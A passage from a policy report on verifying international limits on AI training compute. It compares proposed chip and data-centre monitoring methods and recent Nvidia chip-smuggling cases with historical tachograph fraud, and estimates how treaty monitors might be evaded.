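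This is much better evidence than the 95% figure because Kimpson tested disguises. But Kimpson chose those disguises, and a government with months to prepare might find others. The method also depends on an initial recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. The Verifier would therefore have to supervise the recording as well as own the sensor. Under a treaty that allowed training below some limit, the monitor would also have to distinguish permitted from prohibited training, which is harder than distinguishing training from inference.

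Scher and Thiergart suggest making large-scale training impractical instead of trying to detect it. In their example, chips are divided into groups of 128, with fast connections within each group but a very slow link to the outside. The link can carry the text of users' questions and answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in training. They thought this would need only small changes to existing technology and physical access to the site. Newer methods for splitting a training run across distant sites may make it less effective.

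### Re-running a sample of the work

A Verifier can check a claim about training by repeating part of the training. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in a long series of small steps. A Verifier who has the data, the code and the weights from one point in training can repeat the next steps and check whether they produce the weights the developer reported.

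Jia and colleagues used this idea in a method called Proof-of-Learning. Shavit turned it into a scheme for regulators in 2023, and the idea of logging training snapshots on the chips themselves comes from that scheme. As Ansari describes it, the check would work like this:

1. Firmware on the chips saves a snapshot of the weights from time to time and records its hash.
2. The Prover keeps the records needed to explain how the training got from one snapshot to the next.
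3. Inspectors examine the logs from a sample of chips.
4. The Prover supplies the training record to a neutral computer cluster that both sides trust.
5. The cluster repeats selected parts of the training and compares the results with the recorded hashes.

The hashes date from the time of the training, so the Prover cannot invent a different history afterwards. The Verifier needs to repeat only parts of the run, as long as the Prover could not predict which ones. If 1% of the declared pieces of work were false, checking 300 at random would find at least one false one about 95% of the time.

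An honest repeat may not match the original exactly, because computers round off numbers and the result can change slightly with the order in which a chip adds them up. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking training, measures how large these rounding differences are and accepts anything within that range, which leaves a dishonest Prover some room to cheat. The alternative is to reproduce the rounding exactly, but the Prover would then have to record details such as the type of chip, the software versions and how it divided the work.

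Some researchers want to replace the repeated computation with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing anything else about it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that replaying snapshots takes little computation but gives only statistical assurance, while zero-knowledge proofs do not require anyone to trust the hardware. But these proofs take a lot of computation to produce. In one demonstration, a GPU took 803 seconds to prove that a medium-sized language model had correctly processed a single text of about 2,000 tokens (word fragments). *OVIG* describes current proof systems as too computationally demanding for routine training of large models.

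Re-running shows that the declared work was real. Baker and colleagues would check for other work by comparing the declared work with the total that the chips could have done, estimated from sensors such as power meters. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If verified work and idle time account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 chip-hours allow at most 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 7% of the European Union's 10²⁵ threshold, so the Prover could not have hidden a run of that size there in that month.

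### Fingerprinting all the traffic

A Prover who secretly trains a model in a monitored data centre still has to get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues), published by Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative in April 2026, proposes recording a hash of everything that enters or leaves the data centre.

Every network link to the outside would pass through a gateway device. The device would overwrite the parts of each data packet where someone could hide a message, using random numbers that the Prover and the Verifier generate together so that neither controls them. It would also even out the timing of the packets, since the timing could carry a hidden message too. It would then hash the contents and send only the hashes to the Verifier.

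The Prover needs to know that the device is not leaking secrets along with the hashes, so a glass splitter on the fibre gives it an identical copy of the outgoing signal. The Prover recalculates the hashes and checks that the signal contains nothing else. Both sides have to trust the splitter, which they can inspect, but neither has to trust the other's processors. The Prover stores the original data and must later produce whatever the Verifier asks to check.

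The main remaining leak is through the AI's answers. Because a repeat run may differ slightly from the original, the Prover could hide about a tenth of a bit in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in less than three days. Faked hardware failures could leak about a kilobit a day, so getting the same model out that way would take some 22 million years. Making AI calculations exactly repeatable would largely close the leak through answers, and developers have made progress on that.

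Nobody had built the device when the proposal appeared. Its parts have precedents in stock exchanges and military networks. Cankaya and colleagues expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, compared with 100 gigabits a second on a typical link at the edge of a data centre.

### A system for rivals

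Cankaya has since developed the idea into a complete system at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In the 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes that the Prover and the Verifier are hostile states with the best hackers in the world. The system uses seals and chip keys as extra protection, but never as the only defence.

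Two rivals may never agree to trust the same chip. Researchers have shown that someone at a chip factory can add a back door that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

The system therefore relies on guards, cameras and duplicate computers. Devices on the network cables send hashes of the traffic to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the data and a list of what each stretch of traffic was. The Verifier later picks hashes at random, and the Prover feeds the matching data into an isolated room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster re-runs the work and checks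 it against the rules, and a verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree.

A second kind of check would test what is in a machine's memory. The Verifier fills the memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the memory still holds hidden data, the machine must fetch any missing pieces from elsewhere, and its reply should arrive late. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun testing this method.

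Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to work with AI chips already in use. The complete system does not exist yet, and the working paper invites readers to find its flaws. The system is easier to apply to inference than to training, because a few hundred chips can answer users' questions as a self-contained group with only modest traffic to the outside. To monitor training, the Verifier would have to treat a whole cluster as one unit or tap the far faster connections between the chips.

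A mismatched hash may mean cheating, a software error or a bit of memory flipped by a cosmic ray. If the Verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, the Prover can cheat and blame the equipment. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, but leaves the details to negotiators.

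### What is ready

Ansari's survey rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Some appear at more than one level, because a simple version is ready and a secure one is not:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud records; workload classification with a cooperative operator; rough power monitoring; physical inspection; export controls |
| Near-term | Workload classification that resists evasion; a chip registry; attestation with existing commercial features |
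| Needs research and development | Metering compute on the chip; proof of training; FlexHEG; off-switches; attestation secure enough for a treaty |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign; limits on connections built into chips |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as metering on the chip and proof of training, are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them, then another four years before enough chips have them. By then, the few companies and countries that now dominate advanced chip production may have lost the power to insist on them. Ansari puts that point between about 2032 and 2036.

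The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. Kimpson's prototype, which came seven months after the ratings, is evidence that cheap sensors outside the chip may progress faster than new chips.

Physical inspection is the main exception, since it would be central to a treaty and is possible now. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. None of these needs new hardware, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to silence its staff.

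### Revealing tampering or stopping the chip

Petrie and Aarne think the right standard of security depends on what the Prover is promising. If the Verifier only wants to know what chips have already done, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because a government that wants to stay in the agreement cannot risk inspectors finding thousands of opened enclosures. But if the Prover is making a promise about the future, marks of tampering may not matter, because a government that openly abandons the agreement no longer needs to hide its tampering. For promises about the future, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when it detects an intrusion.

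Ansari also favours tamper evidence against states, and sorts possible cheats into three tiers:

| Adversary | What it could realistically try | What the hardware must do |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial company | Mostly changes to software and disguised workloads | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| Well-resourced group that is not a state | Physical attacks on selected chips | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
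| State | Laboratory attacks on single chips; interference with the supply chain | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

The argument is that even a state could not take thousands of chips apart one by one in a laboratory. This is convincing for the chips but less so for the seals around them. Petrie and Aarne accept that people have defeated some Cold War seals, but doubt that anyone could do this unnoticed across much of a data centre. Johnston's team needed a median of 43 seconds to defeat a seal. At that rate, one practised person could defeat 10,000 in about 120 hours, so the cameras and guards would have to make it difficult. A back door added at the factory is an even bigger problem, since nobody would have to open the enclosure.

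Supporters of off-switches want chips that cannot do forbidden work. Evidence of cheating may arrive after a dangerous model exists, and it doesn't stop thieves or smugglers from using chips that inspectors can't reach. A chip that needs a new licence every few weeks would soon become useless to a thief or smuggler.

The objection is mainly political. Whoever controls the licences can shut down another country's data centres, and Ansari expects many governments to find that unacceptable. The licences could require signatures from a majority of governments, but a country might still fear being outvoted. Petrie and Aarne consider giving every chip a basic level of performance that nobody can revoke, but nobody could then fix a security flaw in that basic mode without the chip owner's cooperation. A faulty sensor in a self-disabling enclosure could also destroy an honest operator's chip.

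Petrie and Aarne put the tamper-evident enclosure first in their research plan. They estimate that engineers could adapt existing methods to AI chips with two to ten person-years of work and deploy the result within one to three years. Under their plan, a separate project, perhaps run by governments with access to secret research on hardware security, would develop an enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state.

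## How are today's controls on AI chips evaded?

In recent cases, US prosecutors have described smuggling schemes that used false buyers, front companies and shipments through third countries. None of the schemes discussed here depended on defeating a security lock inside a chip. Other Chinese companies rented chips in data centres abroad, which gave them the same computing power without smuggling.

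No government is known to require the kind of training monitor that researchers have proposed, so nobody has yet had one to evade. US export controls are the closest existing test, because they too set rules that chip holders can profit by breaking, and officials struggle to check compliance once the chips have been sold. As Ansari points out, the controls rely on somebody being able to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing so.

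### What the rules restrict

The United States restricts exports of AI chips above certain performance thresholds, mainly to limit what Chinese companies can use to develop advanced AI. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the destination country and on the user. The rules cover the user because a Chinese company could otherwise take delivery at a foreign branch. Since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, exporters have needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company is. Two identical chips in the same Malaysian building can therefore have a different legal status, depending on which company uses them.

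*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the United States still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, but not sales of the newer Blackwell generation. The licence conditions cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States, and require the buyer to screen remote users (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory must also confirm the capabilities of every shipment before it leaves the United States, which is stricter than the rule for American driving-hours recorders. But the laboratory's test can't show where the chips go afterwards.

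### What prosecutors describe

*Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that US authorities arrested four people in November 2025 for allegedly smuggling the chips. The chips allegedly went from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand. CyberScoop dates the shipments to between 2023 and 2025. In another case, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand.

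The evidence is firmer in a Houston case, because Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash. Prosecutors also accused two other men of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI firm. Both men pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China, which adds that many of the chips were the model that Washington had just decided to let Nvidia sell to China.

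A far larger case expanded in December 2026, when prosecutors added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to an indictment that already named two former officials of the American server maker Super Micro. ChinaTechNews.com's *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the alleged scheme involved about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and for customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of the Super Micro defendants is awaiting trial. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

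The indictment also alleges that the conspirators deceived US inspectors with dummy servers, non-working physical replicas kept for inspections after the real machines had left for China. As in ghosting, the inspector saw everything he expected to see. But running a calculation on one of the dummy servers would have exposed it as a fake, a weakness that a ghosting driver's charts did not have.

### How many chips?

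Prosecutions give only a minimum for the number of AI chips smuggled. The best-known estimate of the total comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their 2025 paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, puts the number smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they had to work from indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals.

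The court cases can be put on roughly the same scale by assuming a price of $30,000 per chip:

| Figure | Approximate number of chips | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Houston case, at least $160 million | 5,300 | Includes attempted exports |
| December 2026 indictment, $2.5 billion | 42,000 if chips made up half the value of the servers | Unproven; the share is a guess |
| Estimate for 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Indirect evidence |

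If the median estimate is right, the Houston case was equivalent to about 4% of one year's smuggling, though this is only a rough comparison because the figures cover different periods. The larger case suggests that the bottom of the range, 10,000 chips, may be too low. If the allegations are true, that single scheme moved several times as many, although it may have taken more than a year.

These cases also over-represent chips that American companies sold or shipped, because US investigators can get those companies' records most easily. They would have more trouble finding a resale between two companies in Asia.

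### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it rents in another country, sending its instructions over the internet. Companies generally treated this as a lawful way to avoid the controls, because the exporter had delivered the chips to a permitted owner in a permitted place.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule to close this route. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

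According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips since 19 November if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies based in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent is based there. A data centre that already provided this much has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

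"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Running nonstop at full speed, that many would take about five months to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule therefore allows a good deal of smaller work, but makes it hard to train a frontier model at one site without a licence.

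Data centres that are linked to work as a single unit count together towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows how a threshold gives companies a reason to organise their operations around it. Ansari notes that cloud providers' customer checks have a related weakness, because a customer whom one provider turns away can divide the work among several others.

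The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. If a Chinese company rents through a front company elsewhere, someone has to find out who owns the front company, and nothing on the chip can show that.

It is less clear whether all the earlier rentals were lawful. In the new rule, BIS made statements about their legal status that Morrison Foerster considers contestable. The firm also reports that BIS, citing the risk of diversion, extended its licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. US-based companies are largely exempt there, provided they meet reporting requirements.

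### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification checks where a chip is without anyone visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. As with attestation, the signature shows which chip replied, and nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time.

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to reply to a server puts an upper limit on the distance between them. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 10 milliseconds. Light covers about 3,000 kilometres in that time, so the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, allowing for the return trip. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly than light in a vacuum, so the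 chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres.

A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be in China or may be nearby on a congested network. The system therefore needs trusted servers fairly close to the data centres, and officials need a rule for chips that reply late or stop replying. The check also relies on the secret key staying inside the chip, because anyone who copied the key could reply from somewhere else.

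In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their own chips, and Reuters reported that the software could estimate a chip's location from such delays. It could help an honest operator prove that its chips had not moved, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some kind of check. On 9 December 2026, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the act, and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The bill also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but Nvidia helped get another export measure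 removed from the previous year's bill.

The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require location verification. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the draft would also accept facility inspections or company declarations. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement and let the department choose the method.

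The choice would matter a great deal. These are the likely results for the kinds of evasion described above:

| Check | Dummy servers | Resale through a third country | Rental by a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's declaration | Fails if the company is in on it | Fails if the company is in on it | Depends on what the company must declare |
| Inspection | Works if inspectors test the machines | Works if the chips have already gone | Works only if inspectors also examine customer records |
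| Timed reply | Works, since a replica has no key | Works, or the chip falls silent | Fails, since the chip has not moved |

Rehman, who has no legal training, rightly objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so a company could prepare for them. Truckers had the same opportunity before the inspection week of May 2026, and some parked their trucks that week.

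Chip makers object to the tracking itself. Newsroom America reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could do it. Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since a feature can be easy to build and still untested against smugglers.

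Nvidia has also argued that building back doors or off-switches into chips would help hackers. The argument is stronger against off-switches than against timed replies, which do not stop a chip from working. But timed replies still need software with access to a secret key, and any such software can have flaws.

China's objections are broader. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's reaction in July to the plan to put three chip measures in the defence bill. A year earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chips it designed for the Chinese market contained back doors. A timed reply reveals little more than a chip's rough distance, but a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm that an American chip sends nothing else.

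### Why the known evasion is mostly procedural

All the methods in these prosecutions are procedural evasion. The accused allegedly lied about who was buying the chips or where they were going, and in one case showed inspectors the wrong machines. The chips worked as Nvidia had designed them.

In the British tachograph survey of 1998, procedural evasion accounted for 68% of drivers' convictions and 71% of operators', even though these offenders also had a tachograph they could tamper with. The share is higher for AI chips, perhaps only because there is so little to tamper with. An H100 runs as well in Shenzhen as in Singapore, so a smuggler who gets one to Shenzhen doesn't have to disable anything to use it.

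## Which ways of cheating would carry over to AI, and where does the comparison fail?

Every main kind of tachograph cheating has a counterpart in published work on AI monitoring. Methods that don't involve tampering with the monitor seem most likely to carry over, and chip smugglers already use them. The comparison is weakest when the cheat is a government, because a government may control the police, the power grid and the workshops at the same time, which no haulage company ever did.

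The predictions about cheating on training monitors apply only if governments first make those monitors compulsory. Their confidence levels are judgements based on the transport record and the early chip cases, not calculations.

### Chips that nobody declared

A ghosting driver showed the officer a set of charts that looked complete, so the officer had no reason to ask for others. Undeclared compute would work the same way, since a Verifier could check every declared chip and find nothing wrong.

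If a binding limit on training comes into force, at least six of the first ten violations to become public will probably involve no tampering with monitors. Confidence of about 80% seems reasonable, because procedural evasion, which leaves the monitor intact, accounted for roughly 70% of the British tachograph convictions of 1998 and for all the methods alleged in the recent smuggling cases. However, well-hidden tampering may never become public, so the prediction could come true even if tampering is common.

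The best reason to doubt it is that hidden chips still need electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a small hidden site with sixteen H100s and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, but most businesses use much less at night. In a sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, fewer than 1% had a load as steady as a training site's. A hidden site with its own meter would therefore stand out.

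Electricity companies already look for smaller loads than this. Sacramento's electricity company picked out customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts and gave lists of them to police looking for cannabis growers. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at about 4,000 sites at the peak. The electricity company there cut the theft by more than 80%, partly by comparing the power it sent down its lines with the power its meters recorded.

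That success depended on the growers stealing electricity, which left a gap between supply and metered use. A cheat who pays the bill leaves no such gap. Parshall also accepts that grid data cannot directly reveal a small site behind the meter of a larger business. About 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to hide one, so inspectors would have to visit some of them. Parshall assumes that the electricity data are trustworthy and leaves out power generated off the grid. Checking those data makes hiding chips riskier for a private company, but the analysis offers little evidence about governments.

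### One training run that looks like many

Ghosting made one driver's long day look like shorter days worked by two people. A developer could similarly split one large training run into several that each look small. Ansari reports that the research organisation RAND found that training the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could in theory pass as 58 runs of 10²² FLOP. That figure comes only from dividing the total, and does not show that the 58 pieces could together produce a model.

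In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Low-communication training reduces this need by having each site train its own copy of the model for a number of steps before exchanging updates with the others. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet at sites that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Such methods make it much more feasible to split a run among cloud providers, though nobody knows how likely developers are to try.

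Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the cost of passing three existing or proposed thresholds using sites too small for any proposed registration rule, with ordinary internet connections:

| Threshold | Cost of the hardware | Ordinary run that would produce an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, a draft treaty from MIRI | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
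| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Splitting is a cheap way to get past a low threshold, but it becomes very expensive when the threshold is high. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model that an ordinary run a fifth of the size could match.

The estimates are also very uncertain. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶, so Rahman had to extrapolate a long way. Rahman estimated that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4,700 small sites. Parshall used a modified version of the same simulator, assumed faster connections, and estimated about 300. Inspectors would find a cheat with 4,700 sites much more easily than one with 300.

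*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) makes the best case that regulators could catch a training run split into smaller jobs on rented chips. It assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that these companies can record how much compute each job uses and how much data it sends and receives. If the companies reported large jobs to a central body, that body could add up the compute from a customer's jobs that followed one another or exchanged a lot of data. It would then investigate any total above the threshold. A customer can disguise training by adding other activity, but can't avoid using the compute that training needs.

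This is convincing for a run cut into consecutive pieces, but less so for pieces that run at the same time, because the method fails if they exchange almost no data. Seferis and Fist thought so little exchange was unlikely at frontier scale, since the experiments they knew of had only reached models with about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Rahman reports that a later model, Covenant-72B, had more than 72 billion and that its developers compressed the updates 146-fold with little loss of quality. The method also starts from the customer's identity, which a front company can hide, and cloud companies do not yet routinely pool these records.

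Splitting a training run across sites does not prove cheating. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) presents distributed training as a promising route to frontier AI in Europe. A regulator who found a run spread over five sites would still have to show that the developer meant to evade the rules.

If a government imposes a binding limit with serious penalties, there is perhaps a 50% chance that within three years somebody will be publicly shown to have split a training run to stay under it. The figure would be higher if such cases always came to light. The current European and Californian thresholds are a poor test because they only add duties such as safety checks and reporting. Rahman estimates that splitting a run to stay under the European threshold would make it about three times as expensive, and few developers would pay that much to avoid those duties.

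### False inputs to a sound monitor

Magnets and simulated gearboxes defeated digital tachographs without breaking their encryption. A training monitor could likewise work as designed but receive false information, such as a wrong count of operations or a misleading description of a job.

*flop around and find out llm training workload size* describes a small test in which the tester built a tool to estimate the compute used in training language models, and designed jobs to mislead it. The tool's median error was 10.4% on ordinary jobs and about 25% on the misleading ones. It underestimated the worst job by 41%. At that rate, a run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be estimated at 10²⁵.

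This is a smaller deception than many in road transport. About 53% of the journey had been hidden in the case of the truck that French gendarmes stopped in 2026. A regulator could also allow for the error by investigating every run measured at more than 59% of the limit, though it would then investigate some honest developers too. But this result came from one tester working alone, and a company with a large budget might well cheat more effectively.

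The first publicly proven case of someone defeating a working training monitor to evade a rule will probably involve false inputs rather than broken encryption or a stolen key. The tachograph record alone would justify high confidence, but about 65% seems right for AI because the suspect would own the chip that holds the key. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem for chips that report their own location. Ansari adds that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in the protected areas of commercial processors, and that these products are generally not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

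Inputs are much harder to fake when the Verifier has several sources that must agree, as European regulators found with the tachograph's second motion source. For this reason, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent kinds of evidence, ranging from features inside the chip to interviews with staff.

### People who install, repair and hold keys

Corrupt fitters could make a false tachograph look official. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a cheat might compromise a monitored chip during manufacture, after diverting it to a secret data centre, or inside a known one. All three are easier with help from somebody who makes, ships, installs or repairs the equipment.

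Repairs would provide many opportunities to cheat. According to Rahman, Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 GPUs, or one for every 50,000 hours of GPU use. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day. By comparison, a truck needs a tachograph inspection only once every two years.

At least one of the first five violations at declared sites to become public will probably (about 75% confidence) involve someone with authorised access to the monitor or its keys. This estimate is based on how often fitters took part in tachograph fraud.

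Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor for the same monitor, which would lock if the processors' results differed. A corrupt technician in one bloc would then need an accomplice in the other. This is a stronger version of the tachograph's split key, but both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, and somebody would have to open it for repairs. Under a treaty between states, the monitored state might not need to bribe anyone, because the technicians on site could already be its employees.

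### Outages as excuses

A driver with a blown fuse could blame an electrical fault, and the officer could learn little from one fuse. A large data centre has enough failures for inspectors to judge whether the number is plausible. At Meta's failure rate, 10,000 chips would have about 144 failures in 30 days. If failures were independent, the number would rarely exceed 180, so a site that reported 250 would need to explain the excess. Real failures come in clusters, for instance when cooling breaks down, so inspectors would need to allow a wider margin.

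Meta's figure is for the training hardware, though, and nobody knows how often new monitors would fail. It would be easiest to blame a gap in the data on a faulty monitor in the first few months. Within two years of the first agreement that monitors at least 10,000 chips, the parties will probably (about 70%) argue publicly over whether such a gap came from a fault or from cheating. The estimate would be higher if governments did not often settle these arguments in private.

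An agreement can make the excuse less useful even if nobody can disprove it. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Negotiators could treat missing data similarly, as the law of carriage does when it requires a carrier to prove that it looked after the goods.

### Older chips

Paper and digital tachographs have both been in use since 2006, and hauliers can still lawfully use either for domestic transport. Likewise, if governments required monitors in new AI chips, existing chips would keep working without them. Aarne and Petrie propose that owners register these older chips, but think consumer graphics processors could probably be exempt. They accept that malicious actors might still get small amounts of unregistered compute, but doubt that this would prevent control of the most powerful models.

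Chip prices would help show how much buyers want to avoid monitors. Within two years of a rule requiring monitors in new chips, used chips without them will probably sell for more than monitored chips of similar performance (about 60% confidence). The estimate is no higher because new chips may be so much better that few buyers want old ones at any price. A higher price would not prove that the buyers were cheats, since honest companies may also fear that a monitor will leak their secrets.

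Monitors outside the chip, such as current sensors and network taps, would also cover older chips at a declared site, but older chips elsewhere would remain a weakness because inspectors can't attach a sensor to a chip they haven't found.

### Countries without monitors

Some European governments barely enforced the tachograph rules. Industry sources told Anderson of two member states where almost nobody bought tachograph charts, and some governments ignored the EU's target of inspecting 1% of charts.

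AI developers can benefit from a country's permissive rules without going there. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reported in May that Chinese companies could legally rent compute from clouds in third countries or in the United States. The American rule of November 2026 limited this access.

A truck from a lax country must still drive into Germany to deliver goods there, so German officers can stop it. But a model trained in a lax country can be sent to Germany as a file, or answer questions over the internet from a data centre abroad. If some countries require training monitors while others with large data centres do not, there is about an 85% chance that at least one developer will move a large run to a country without them within three years. The estimate is this high partly because the move might be entirely legal.

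Countries that control the supply of chips could refuse to sell them to places without monitoring. Scher and Thiergart argue that concentrating chips in fewer countries, for example through export controls, reduces how many governments must cooperate. Tachograph regulators could not withhold trucks in this way, because too many companies and countries made them. Withholding chips works only while chip production stays concentrated and smugglers move relatively few chips.

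### Fewer sites to watch

Inspectors could guard the largest training sites around the clock, which would be impossible with six million trucks and buses. Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts for two years. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States draw enough power to hide such a load in one place. The largest runs are therefore much easier to monitor than we would expect from experience with road transport.

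The advantage shrinks if developers can spread a training run over many small sites. Ansari warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres. Rahman also rates a chip registry among the best countermeasures, because splitting a run makes it less efficient, so it needs more chips. He expects little from limiting internet speeds or monitoring internet traffic.

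### A government as the suspect

A haulier could falsify its own charts, but not the port photographs and ferry tickets that helped expose the fraud. A government suspected of cheating on AI may control the electricity company, the internet providers, the customs records and the police, so much of the equivalent evidence would come from the suspect. This is probably the main reason that monitoring AI would be harder than experience with transport suggests.

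Whistleblowers would face greater danger too. Baker and colleagues note that programmes to encourage whistleblowing depend on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Parshall estimates that repairs alone would occupy one or two full-time technicians for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over about 130 hidden sites. Electricians, internet installers and building staff might also notice something. A private company would have to worry about all of them, but a government could use soldiers or people with security clearances.

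Rival powers would partly make up for this by using their intelligence agencies to search for each other's violations, a kind of scrutiny that small hauliers have rarely faced. Aarne and Petrie expect the agencies to report what they find to an international body, as they do with nuclear weapons technology.

### A calculation can be repeated

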